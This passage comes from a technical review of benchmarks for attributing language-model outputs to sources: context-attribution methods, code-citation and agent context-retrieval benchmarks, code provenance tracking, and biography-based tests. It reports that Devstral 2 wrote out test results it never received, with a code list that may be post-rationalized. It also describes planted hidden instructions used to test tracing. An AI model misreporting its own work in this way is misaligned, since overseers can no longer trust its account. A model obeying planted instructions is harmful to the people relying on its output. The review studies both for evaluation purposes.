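Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly with no segments and 60% with all six. It gets 55% with only the top three segments and 50% without them. Sufficiency is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.75, and necessity is (60 − 50)/(60 − 40) = 0.5. The combined score is their geometric mean, √(0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61. All of this is measured on the models before the extra training.

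A consistency score then compares each method's rankings before and after training, giving most weight to the top positions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the combined score and consistency. These are the results for the top three segments:

| Model | Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Combined | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ContextCite | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
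| | TokenShapley | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| | TracLLM | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | ContextCite | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| | TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
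| | TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| | TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Sufficiency is higher than necessity in every row, probably because the segments repeat each other, like the two copies of the news report. On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three segments alone gave the model the full benefit of the context, but taking them out removed less than half of that benefit.

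The Llama results are too coarse to rank the methods. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, every sufficiency and necessity score on this model is a multiple of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This suggests the six segments helped the model answer only eight more questions, so one question could change a score by 0.125.

Consistency is low throughout. Two random rankings of six segments would score about 0.32 on average, and TracLLM and AttriBoT scored only 0.34 to 0.36 on the two smaller models. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows. That is plausible, because the scores of the three methods that delete text also fell after training, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. But six segments with similar effects could change places because of small, random differences. Training a model on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change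 anyway.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a segment that contributes to an answer should keep its rank after the model learns its content, but this is also debatable. Keeping the rank would be reasonable for a measure of support, which does not depend on the model. For a measure of influence, a change can be correct, because a model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage that contains it.

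### Telling memory from the prompt

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether influence scores could be used to identify which segments the model had been trained on. They used each method's scores to label the segments, assuming that the model had already learned the content of any relevant segment that had little effect on the answer. Source separation precision is the share of segments labeled correctly. Because the model had been trained on half the segments, guessing gives 0.5 on average. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, and the other methods were also close to 0.5.

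This shows that the scores cannot separate the two kinds of segment here, but the test may be impossible for any measure of influence to pass. It includes only questions that the model, once trained, answers correctly with no segments in the prompt. The model therefore doesn't need the held-out segments either, and deleting one should also have little effect. A fairer test would need questions that require one fact the model knows from training and another it can find only in the prompt.

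### Is the grading circular?

Trinh and colleagues also object that researchers grade removal-based methods with removal-based scores. Leave-one-out finds the source whose deletion lowers the answer's probability most, and the top-1 drop measures that decrease. ContextCite fits a sum of scores to the effects of random deletions, and the linear datamodeling score tests how well such a sum predicts the effects of random deletions. The choice of score can change which method ranks higher. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, AttriBoT's top-1 drop was twice ContextCite's, but ContextCite had the higher linear datamodeling score, 0.87 against 0.85.

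If influence means the effect of removing a source, however, this kind of grading is legitimate, because it compares a fast estimate with the quantity it estimates, and the estimate can be wrong. In Trinh and colleagues' own results for Llama 3 8B, ContextCite had a larger top-1 drop than AttriBoT on all three datasets. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this score, so AttriBoT's shortcuts must have missed some of the most influential sources. The top-2 drop can also show leave-one-out's weakness when a prompt contains duplicates.

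Nguyen argues more generally that a test should match the question a method is meant to answer. In Nguyen's experiment, the scores from a gradient method failed a standard mathematical check because they did not add up to the total change they were supposed to explain. Yet they ranked words better than chance for 91% of outputs when the top-ranked words were deleted, and for 78% when those words were restored. Judging the method by this check alone would have meant rejecting useful rankings.

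The objection is stronger when researchers treat a good removal score as proof that a method has found where the model's knowledge came from, because deleting text from the prompt cannot show that. AttriBoT's main test is also narrow. Liu and colleagues grade it by how well it finds the sources that the large model's own leave-one-out scores pick out, so it gets no credit for finding a duplicated source that leave-one-out misses. They also compared its rankings with evidence that people had marked in HotpotQA. That check is independent, but it measures whether a source supports the answer rather than whether it influenced the answer.

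Trinh and colleagues' alternative only partly avoids the problem, because its necessity score still depends on deleting text, although it measures the effect on correct answers instead of on probabilities. They also note that their overall score ranks the methods differently from the older scores. But they calculated it on WMDP-Cyber++ and the older scores on other datasets, so either the datasets or the scoring could explain the difference.

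Another approach is to plant a misleading text and test whether a method can find it. The text might be a false statement or a hidden instruction to praise a paper under review. If the model gives the answer the text was designed to produce, which it would hardly have given otherwise, researchers know the cause without calculating a removal score. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of test to show that a method based on attention weights could find planted texts more accurately than TracLLM, so the test does not automatically favour methods that delete text. ContextCite ranks a planted instruction first in more than 95% of cases. But planted texts are easier to trace than most evidence, because they have a strong effect and the model has not already learned the answer they produce. A method that finds them may still miss an ordinary passage that agrees with what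 the model has already learned.

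## Benchmarks for code

Citations to code are easier to check than citations to most other texts. Developers keep a project's code in a repository, a collection of files with a recorded history, so the possible sources of a claim about the code form a closed set. A citation can name a file and a range of lines, and a short program can check that both exist.

Arafat (2025) gives three examples of errors by models that answered questions about Python projects without seeing the code. ChatGPT cited a file called auth/validator.py, which does not exist. Code Llama cited lines 800 to 850 of a file that ends at line 664. Mistral cited the code that matches web requests to functions, but not the separate file that defines the error for a forbidden request. A program can easily check whether cited files and lines exist, which would catch the first two errors but not Mistral's omission, because the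 lines that Mistral cited are real.

The cited lines may also exist but not support the claim. If an answer says that a function retries a failed connection five times, but the cited lines set the limit at three, the citation still passes the check.

### Questions about a repository

Arafat tested six small open models on 180 questions about 30 Python repositories, including Django, NumPy and PyTorch. Most questions came from templates such as "Where is X implemented?", filled in with terms from each project. The rest came from online discussions in which developers referred to particular files or lines. For every question, Arafat asked the models for citations in the form `[file:start-end]`.

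The system splits the code into functions, classes and methods, searches them with BM25 and an embedding model, and puts up to 12,000 characters of the results in the prompt. After the model answers, a program checks that the cited lines overlap with code from the prompt. If the model cites nothing valid, the program can add the location of the highest-ranked result.

Arafat reports a "citation accuracy" of 92% with both search methods combined, 78% with embeddings alone and 74% with BM25 alone. This is the share of answers with at least one valid citation. It is a much weaker standard than citation precision, since an answer with one valid citation and four invalid ones would count as accurate. The program supplied the citation in 32% of the answers that passed, so by these figures the models produced a valid citation of their own in only about 63% of all answers. The separate rates for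 the six models range from 62% for Mistral-7B to 88% for DeepSeek-Coder and average about 76%, which matches neither the 92% nor the 63%.

It is also unclear why a better search should raise this score, because the program compares the citations only with the code the search found, even if it was the wrong code. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how often the cited code supported the answer. Arafat acknowledges that a model can cite the right code but misinterpret it, and that the check would not detect this.

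The results on the 112 questions that need several files are more informative. Text search alone found all the necessary files for 58% of them. Arafat then had the system follow import statements, the lines in which one file declares that it uses another, and the figure rose to 82%. For a question about how the Werkzeug library checks web requests, text similarity ranked the file that defines the relevant error 18th, and following the imports moved it to third. The early documents in MuSiQue's chains are hard to find for the same reason, because they share few words with the answer. In code, however, developers write down many of the connections between files, so a program can follow them.

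Newer benchmarks also call for specific locations in the code. In *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), a coding agent drafts the reference answers and is instructed to support them with file paths and line ranges. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) uses a judge model to score each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and specificity. Specificity means the answer refers to particular files or functions, so an answer could score well on it even if it names the wrong ones.

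### Finding the code needed for a repair

A coding agent is a language model that can search, read and edit files over many steps. *ContextBench* (2026) measures how well agents find the code they need to resolve an issue, such as a bug report. Its 1,136 issues come from 66 repositories in eight programming languages and were chosen from four existing benchmarks for their difficulty. Each issue comes with a patch, the code change that resolved it.

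Annotators started from the patch, followed the functions, classes and variables it depended on, and marked the lines needed to write it. GPT-5 then had five attempts to write a working patch from the marked lines alone. If any attempt passed the project's tests, the researchers considered the lines sufficient, and another annotator removed those that seemed unnecessary. If all five failed, two more annotators repeated the work in turn, and the three agreed on a final version. The average issue took about 40 minutes to annotate and has about 460 marked lines in four files.

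This procedure relies less on opinion than most labelling, because running the tests shows whether a patch works. But GPT-5 may have seen some of these public repairs in training. If so, a working patch would not prove that the marked lines were enough. Some of the hardest issues may also have annotations that never passed the test.

Software records every piece of code the agent opens during the evaluation. Before submitting its patch, the agent must list the files and line ranges it used, much like citations for the patch. The researchers compare this list with the annotation. Recall is the share of the marked code that the agent listed, and precision is the share of the listed code that was marked. If 60 lines are marked and the agent lists 100 lines, 30 of which are marked, recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.3.

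These are the results on a subset of 500 issues:

| Agent | Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | GPT-5 | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 49.0% |
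| Prometheus | GPT-5 | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 51.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.720 | 0.665 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 53.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 | 0.752 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 36.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Devstral 2 | 0.660 | 0.693 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 40.2% |

All four models date from 2025, so current agents may score much higher. Among the agents that used GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent had the highest line recall, although it is the simplest and searches with ordinary shell commands. The researchers conclude that elaborate search tools add little. Yet three of the four more elaborate agents resolved more issues than mini-SWE-agent, and Prometheus resolved the most despite having the lowest line precision. Agreement with the annotation is therefore an imperfect guide to whether an agent can resolve an issue.

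The researchers also conclude that models consistently favour recall over precision. At the line level, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 favoured precision. The two models with higher line recall also resolved more issues, as one would expect if missing code does more harm than extra code, but four models are too few to establish this.

For example, Prometheus failed to fix a fault in Requests, a Python library for web requests. It read two methods of a class but not the code that creates objects of that class. It then passed the class a type of input that the unread code could not handle, and 26 tests failed.

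Low precision is harder to interpret. The annotators marked a compact set of lines sufficient for a repair, so an agent loses precision for listing other code, even though that code can also be helpful. The choice of patch seems to matter less. For 82 issues, the researchers annotated alternative patches that also passed the tests, and the sets of marked code had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.95.

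*ContextBench* also measures how much of the marked code an agent opened but left out of its final list:

drop = 1 − (marked code on the final list / marked code the agent opened).

If an agent opens 50 marked lines and lists 40 of them, its drop is 0.2. The drop was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. The researchers describe the unlisted code as unused, but the list is only the agent's own account. Code the agent read but did not list could still have influenced the patch, and some listed code may have had no effect. Only a deletion test could show which code influenced the patch.

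Devstral 2 may not have needed all the code it read. After seeing an issue, it sometimes wrote an entire debugging session in one response, including test results it had not received. One such response contained 107 actions. The researchers suspect that its training data included these benchmark issues or their solutions. If so, its patches would have come partly from knowledge stored in its weights, and its list of code would be a post-rationalization.

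### Tracing documentation to code

Software documentation contains many claims about code. A manual may say that a program makes five requests at a time by default, and the source of this claim is the line that sets the default. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested whether models could find such sources. People wrote the claims, but the task is the same as attributing a model's statement to code.

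Alor and colleagues chose Crawl4AI, a tool for collecting web pages, and Unity Catalog, a system for managing data. Both projects were created after April 2024, the training cutoff of the most recent of the researchers' three models. The researchers divided the documentation into sections and linked each section by hand to the classes, methods and settings it described. Two of the researchers agreed closely on the links (kappa 0.94). Crawl4AI has 645 links between 112 sections and 29 pieces of code, and Unity Catalog has 155 links between 32 sections and 76 pieces of code.

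For each section, a model received all the code and had to pick the relevant pieces. These are the results in percent, averaged over five runs for the language models:

| Method | Crawl4AI precision | Crawl4AI recall | Crawl4AI F1 | Unity Catalog precision | Unity Catalog recall | Unity Catalog F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.3 | 68.0 | 79.4 | 87.0 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 53.0 | 68.5 | 99.7 | 53.2 | 69.3 |
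| o3-mini | 98.5 | 58.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 | 47.3 | 64.2 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word overlap) | 50.3 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 77.6 | 62.6 | 69.3 |
| BM25 | 33.4 | 65.0 | 44.1 | 12.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 |
| CodeBERT (embeddings) | 22.8 | 87.7 | 36.2 | 6.4 | 100.0 | 12.0 |

In 2025, the three language models, which newer models have since replaced, usually produced correct but incomplete links, the same pattern that Buchmann and Gurevych found on MuSiQue. TF-IDF matched GPT-4o on Unity Catalog, although Alor and colleagues helped the simpler methods by choosing those methods' cut-offs on the test data. CodeBERT's perfect recall there is meaningless because its precision of 6.4% is what a method would get by linking every section to every piece of code.

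On Crawl4AI, the language models found at least 98% of the links to methods but only 42 to 57% of the links to classes. The documentation explicitly named the code in 45 to 49% of the links they found and 9 to 18% of those they missed. Similar names also caused errors. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly inferred that the class CosineStrategy was built on the class ChunkingStrategy.

The models also had to explain each link. A judge model rated 43 to 71% of their explanations of correct links as fully correct, and more than 97% as at least partly correct. Most of the flawed explanations left out details. The benchmark is less informative about false alarms because Alor and colleagues excluded every section that had no source in the code, so the models never had to recognize that a claim had no source.

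### Tracing generated code to training data

When a model writes new code, the user may want to know whether the model copied someone else's work, for example to comply with a licence. The possible sources are the code in the training data, so, as with facts, the search is much larger than in a single repository. But copied code often keeps a recognizable sequence of symbols.

Winnowing, a standard method for detecting plagiarism, removes spaces and comments, converts each run of five characters into a number, and keeps the smallest number from every group of four neighbouring runs. Two pieces of code count as similar if they share a large proportion of these numbers, called fingerprints. The method still works when someone has renamed a few variables, but the search time grows in proportion to the size of the collection.

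*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster search. Its 300-million-parameter model, SourceTracker, learns to give a fragment of code a numerical representation close to that of the complete snippet it came from. HybridSourceTracker uses SourceTracker to find 100 candidates, then ranks them with Winnowing.

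Gurioli and colleagues took 10 million snippets from TheStackV2, a public collection used to train the StarCoder2 code model, and set aside a tenth for testing. For each test, they cut a fragment from a snippet and searched for the original. In half of the fragments, a program replaced some of the repeated names with random characters to imitate a model adapting copied code. The correct source of each fragment is therefore known, but no language model wrote any of the fragments.

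The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks in percent for a search of 100,000 snippets:

| Fragment length | Winnowing | SourceTracker | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 20.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 46.0 | 21.9 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 68.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 84.2 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 tokens | 91.3 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
| 240 tokens | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.2 |
| 480 tokens | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

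Winnowing alone does better than the hybrid method on very short fragments, because SourceTracker often leaves the source out of its 100 candidates and the second step cannot recover it. The hybrid method does better on fragments of 30 tokens (about four lines of code) or more. The scores for the longest fragments are less impressive than they look because, at 480 tokens, 59% of the fragments contain the whole snippet, and the search only has to match that code with itself.

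OLMoTrace, an existing system that looks for long exact matches, scored 26.1% at 7 tokens, 44.3% at 60 and 67.3% at 480. Renaming a variable breaks an exact match, and longer fragments contain more names. The comparison somewhat favours the hybrid method, because OLMoTrace was scored only on renamed fragments and the hybrid on the mixed test. But renaming had only a small effect on the hybrid, so this difference probably explains little of the gap.

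Real training collections contain billions of snippets. Gurioli and colleagues estimate that searching a collection of that size would still take less than a second, but they did not test how accurate the search would be. Accuracy can fall sharply as a collection grows, as Chang and colleagues found for facts.

### Why matching code may not be the source

If 500 files in the training data contain the same ten lines for reading a spreadsheet, and a model writes those lines, a search can return any of the 500. Retraining the model without the returned file would probably change nothing, because the other 499 remain. The model may also have combined what it learned from many similar files, or the task may have only one obvious solution, so a matching file is only a possible source.

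Gurioli and colleagues accept this limit and say that similarity to a snippet does not establish that the model memorized it. They tested only exact and renamed copies because more heavily altered code might derive from many files, leaving no single correct answer. Their score still counts every snippet except the original as an error, including near-identical ones.

To see how serious these errors were, Gurioli and colleagues had a judge model rate the wrong snippets from 1 (independent of the fragment) to 5 (clearly its source). The average rose from 1.4 for 7-token fragments to 2.6 for 480-token fragments, while the true sources averaged 3.5 to 4.9. These ratings measure only resemblance. Gurioli and colleagues suggest that some of the wrong snippets may have influenced the generated code, but there was no generated code, because they had cut the fragments from existing files.

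Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, an earlier study of commercial assistants. They asked Bing Copilot and Gemini for code and for links to further information. They excluded code so simple that the same lines could appear on the web by chance. Two people then independently examined each of the remaining 1,520 links.

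Bifolco and colleagues report that 66% of Bing Copilot's links and 28% of Gemini's were relevant, but by their detailed counts, 56% and 33% matched both the request and the programming language. Fewer links led to code similar to what the assistant had written. By the same counts, Bing Copilot gave at least one link to similar code for 66% of requests, and Gemini did so for 6%. These figures describe early versions of both products, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Bifolco and colleagues believe that both assistants looked for links after writing the code, which would make them unfaithful by design in Wallat and colleagues' sense.

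The annotators gave more weight to names, fixed values and comments than to structure. In one case, software matched all of the generated code to a linked page, but the annotators rejected the page as the source because some of these details differed. In another, the generated code contained the address of a page on GeeksforGeeks, a programming website, and one of the links led to identical code on that site. An unusual detail like this address is much stronger evidence of copying than a common sequence of commands, though the model could have learned the detail from a copy of the page.

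## Benchmarks for biography

Researchers often test attribution on biographies because they divide easily into short facts that are specific enough to check, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out that invented biographies have the further advantage that none of these facts follows from the others. Wikipedia also provides plenty of real biographies, covering both famous and obscure people from many countries and professions.

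*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses software to generate biographies of invented people. Their names combine 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames, enough for 160 million different people. The software gives each person a random birth date, city, university, subject and employer, and inserts these into fixed sentences. A model that states the right birth date almost certainly learned it from this text, because there are 33,600 possible dates. A lucky guess is more likely for employers, because there are only 263.

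### From an infobox to a biography

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, put the facts in the prompt. They used WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the opening text of Wikipedia biographies with their infoboxes, the tables of basic facts beside the articles. The test works as follows:

1. Software turns each infobox entry into a separate sentence, such as "The debutyear is 1993."
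2. A model receives these sentences and writes a biography from them, with instructions not to add outside knowledge or correct the data.
3. Software picks out the names, numbers and other informative words in each sentence of the biography, and links the sentence to any fact that contains the same ones.
4. Where no exact match exists, the software compares words character by character and accepts a similarity of at least 0.75. This is called fuzzy string matching.

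All the facts linked to a sentence share the credit equally. For example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the baseball player Craig Paquette debuted with the Oakland Athletics on June 1, 1992 as a third baseman and outfielder, and that he threw right-handed. This sentence draws on five facts (team, date, year, position and throwing hand), so each would get 0.2 of the credit.

Llama changed the prompt's 1993 to 1992, Paquette's birth year from 1969 to 1968, and his home run total from 99 to 379. Fuzzy matching still links "1992" to "1993" because three of the four digits agree, giving a similarity of exactly 0.75. Rezaee and colleagues designed the matching to tolerate such slips, and the altered year probably did come from the prompt's fact about 1993. But that fact contradicts Llama's claim, so the link is not evidence that the fact supports it.

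The links do not prove influence, because nobody can observe which facts the model relied on, and two sentences can share words for other reasons. Paquette is also a real player, so the model may have remembered something about him despite its instructions. Rezaee and colleagues therefore call the links a "quasi-ground truth" and use them as a reference for comparison.

### How far the methods agree

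Rezaee and colleagues compared each method's top-ranked fact for a given sentence. The methods include LIME, which deletes random sets of facts and fits a simple model to the effects, much as ContextCite does. One version of LIME measures the change in the original sentence's probability, and the other compares the wording of newly written biographies with that sentence. Their own method, ESCI, is a small network trained on a model's prompts and answers to identify which prompt sentences matter. They also asked language models to score the facts.

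These are the published rates of agreement with string matching on Llama's biographies:

| Method | Agreement on the top fact |
|---|---|
| LIME, comparing wording | 94.4% |
| Attention weights | 90.5% |
| ESCI | 71.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B as judge | 25.1% |
| LIME, comparing probabilities | 16.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 12.8% |

The agreement rates depend on a rule for ties. A method agrees with a reference if its top fact has one of the two highest distinct scores in the reference. If the reference scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, only the first two facts count. String matching produces just two distinct scores for a sentence, one for all the linked facts and zero for the rest, so any choice should count as agreement when string matching is the reference. Swapping the method and the reference can therefore change the rate, which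 for leave-one-out and string matching is published as 12.8% in one direction and 100% in the other.

The rule also suggests that the tables contain a mistake. By the definition, rates near 100% should appear where string matching is the reference, but they appear where it is the method under test, so the rows and columns may be swapped. If so, string matching's top fact was among leave-one-out's top two 12.8% of the time. With about 15 sentences per prompt on average, a random choice would succeed about 13% of the time, so the two methods would agree no more often than by chance.

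Even then, the disagreement does not show which method is wrong. Paquette's name appears in the instructions and in two facts, "The name is craig paquette" and "The article title is craig paquette". String matching links both facts to any sentence that names him, but leave-one-out would probably give both a low score, as it does with any duplicated source. The question may also have no good answer, because there is no reason to expect one fact to be the most important in a sentence that combines five.

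LIME's agreement with string matching depends heavily on how it measures the effect of deleting a fact. The version that compares wording agrees in 94.4% of cases, while the version that uses probability agrees in 16.8%. Comparing wording favours facts that share words with the sentence, but a probability can also fall for other reasons. Attention and string matching may agree partly because both favour longer facts, which have more words that can match and more words over which attention is summed.

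Llama and Gemma, used as judges, agreed with each other in 79 to 81% of cases, far more often than either agreed with string matching. This could mean that both detect something that string matching misses, or that they share biases. The contrast is weaker when Rezaee and colleagues score the whole ranking of facts instead of only the top fact. On that measure, where 1 is perfect, the two models scored 0.77 and 0.81 against each other. Their scores with string matching were 0.57 and 0.59 in one direction but 0.82 and 0.81 in the other.

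### Keeping and removing the chosen facts

To test influence more directly, Rezaee and colleagues changed the prompt and had the model write the biography again. As in Trinh and colleagues' experiment, the sufficiency test kept only the facts that a method had selected, and the removal test deleted them. An entailment model then scored how well the new biography supported the original sentence. A good selection should score high in the first test and low in the second, giving a large gap. The last column gives the gap when they used the probability of the original sentence instead. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

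| Method | Only chosen facts | Without chosen facts | Gap | Gap by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, comparing wording | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | 0.625 | 0.505 | 0.120 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Llama judging its own text | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.180 |

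Leave-one-out had a gap of 0.123 when measured by entailment, twice that of string matching. This supports the view that the most influential facts don't always have matching words. But string matching had by far the largest gap in the table when measured by probability, because the facts it keeps contain the exact words of the sentence.

Llama's explanations of its own text were among the weaker on both measures. A model's account of which facts it used is therefore poor evidence of what influenced its text, at least for models of this size.

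Two features of the test make the gaps hard to compare. The methods select different numbers of facts, and selecting more is an advantage in both tests. The random method selects very few, which probably explains much of its negative gap. The entailment score also has no neutral verdict. If the new biography never mentions Paquette's debut, it neither supports nor contradicts the original sentence, but the score has to favour one or the other. This may be why about half of the apparent support remains after the relevant facts are removed. Rezaee and colleagues instead attribute this to the model filling in the missing facts from memory.

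### Teaching a model to name its source

Biographies, like the invented articles of Li and colleagues, can also go into the training data. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) used biographies to teach a model to cite its own training documents, a method they call source-aware training.

Khalifa and colleagues wrote 100,000 short documents, each mixing facts about two to four invented people, and put every fact in only one document. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They first trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the documents with their identifiers. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite their identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

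Whether this worked depended largely on where the identifier appeared in the document. When it appeared only once, at the beginning or end, the model could answer questions but rarely cite the right document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to each fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved much of the problem, but it added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Having the model recite the rest of the document before citing it also worked and harmed the model less.

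With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first citation was right for 47.3% of those. The surname in the question reveals three letters of the identifier, so the model could have guessed some of these citations. Khalifa and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's ten most likely identifiers for pairs of questions about people with the same surname. The lists overlapped little (average Jaccard score 0.08), so the model was not simply guessing from the surname. In a separate experiment on identifier design, they used random eight-digit numbers instead, and the model still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers.

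The method did much worse on ordinary documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on web pages, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and the invented documents of RepliQA, with titles as identifiers. Repeating the title after each fact gave a citation precision of 2.5% on RepliQA. The two results are not directly comparable, because Khalifa and colleagues scored citations only for correct answers, whereas Huang and colleagues scored all citations and their model answered only 27% of the questions correctly. The gap may also reflect wording, which varies much more in ordinary documents than in the fixed sentences of the synthetic biographies.

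Huang and colleagues raised the precision to 24.4% by adding generated questions and answers that restate each fact and give the model practice in naming the document containing it. Repeating the training text raised the share of full documents that the model could name from 27.0% to 74.6%, but when the model had only a question and its own answer, the share fell from 7.8% to 6.0%.

They also found that models could cite Wikipedia fairly well without this training, probably because an article's title is often the name of its subject. GPT-4.1 reached a precision of 23% on Wikipedia questions and 0% on questions from web pages and scientific papers. This shortcut would be especially easy for real biographies, because the article's title is usually the name in the question.

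A model can name the dataset it learned from more easily than the specific document. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to name which of five datasets their answers came from, including one about invented authors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model named the right dataset for 96% of its answers on average. But the datasets covered very different subjects, and a simple comparison of shared words reached 94%.

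### True claims and attributed claims

Whether a claim is true and whether a source supports it are separate questions. For example, according to a table in one Wikipedia article, the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala won one award for *Kick*, but the article's text mentioned several. A claim that he won several would be attributable to the text and still be false. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) argues that the truth of all but the simplest claims is very hard to judge, and that showing readers the source lets them decide for themselves.

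In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activations whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. The classifier reached F1 scores of up to 0.96, but they note that a correctly traced answer can still be wrong.

The best-known score for biographies, from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, falls between the two kinds of test. A model writes a person's biography from its own knowledge or a web search, and annotators divide it into short facts and check each one against Wikipedia. The score of a biography is

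f = facts that Wikipedia supports / all facts in the biography,

and a model's FActScore is the average over all the biographies it agreed to write. If Wikipedia supports 21 of 30 facts, f is 0.7. The score therefore measures support, but by a source that Min and colleagues chose, which may not be the one the model used or cited.

On 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web, 71.5%. These models are long out of date, but Min and colleagues' finding about PerplexityAI's citations is of more lasting interest. Citations appeared on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so having a citation did not make a sentence more likely to be accurate. This comparison does not show whether the cited pages supported the sentences.

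Some of the apparent errors were not the model's. In a sample of 30 PerplexityAI facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, three were annotation mistakes and one came from the contradiction about *Kick*. Seven others required reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia did not mention something it would be expected to include if true.

FActScore also does not penalize omissions, and a model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant facts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a model that had no information about a man called Alexandre Hohagen and explained the Greek origin of "Alexandre" instead. The answer scored highly on an automatic factuality measure used in training.

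For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), software researcher Martin Monperrus asked models for his own biography and counted the false statements himself, without a written source. He can therefore catch errors that someone relying on Wikipedia could not, such as a wrong doctoral supervisor or an invented interest in photography. His summary refers to 29 models, but his results list 33. Thirteen made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Grok 4 made nine and GPT-OSS-20B at least ten.

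These counts are a weak basis for ranking models because they come from one answer per model about one person. They also aren't adjusted for length, although the shortest answer had no errors and the longest, about eight times as long, had the most. Even an answer with no errors doesn't show where the model got its claims. A model that correctly gives 2008 as the year of Monperrus's doctorate may have taken it from his website or another page, or guessed it from the dates of his papers.

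Monperrus also tried to automate the checking by giving judge models a list of the false statements he had already found. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.93 for recognizing them in the biographies, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29. A judge that works from this list cannot detect false statements that aren't on it, so Monperrus would still have to read every new biography himself.

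## Benchmarks for science and medicine

Benchmark makers can turn the citations in scientific papers into test questions. They take a sentence with one citation, replace the citation with a blank, and ask a model which paper belongs there. An answer is correct if it names the cited paper.

These benchmarks count the source an author cited as the correct one. This is reasonable for a sentence that credits someone with assembling a database of exactly 10,297 papers, because probably only one publication fits. It is much less reasonable for a sentence saying that researchers have used neural networks to recommend papers, because many publications fit. People wrote these sentences, so the benchmarks test whether a model can find a source, not what influenced the model's own output.

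### CiteME

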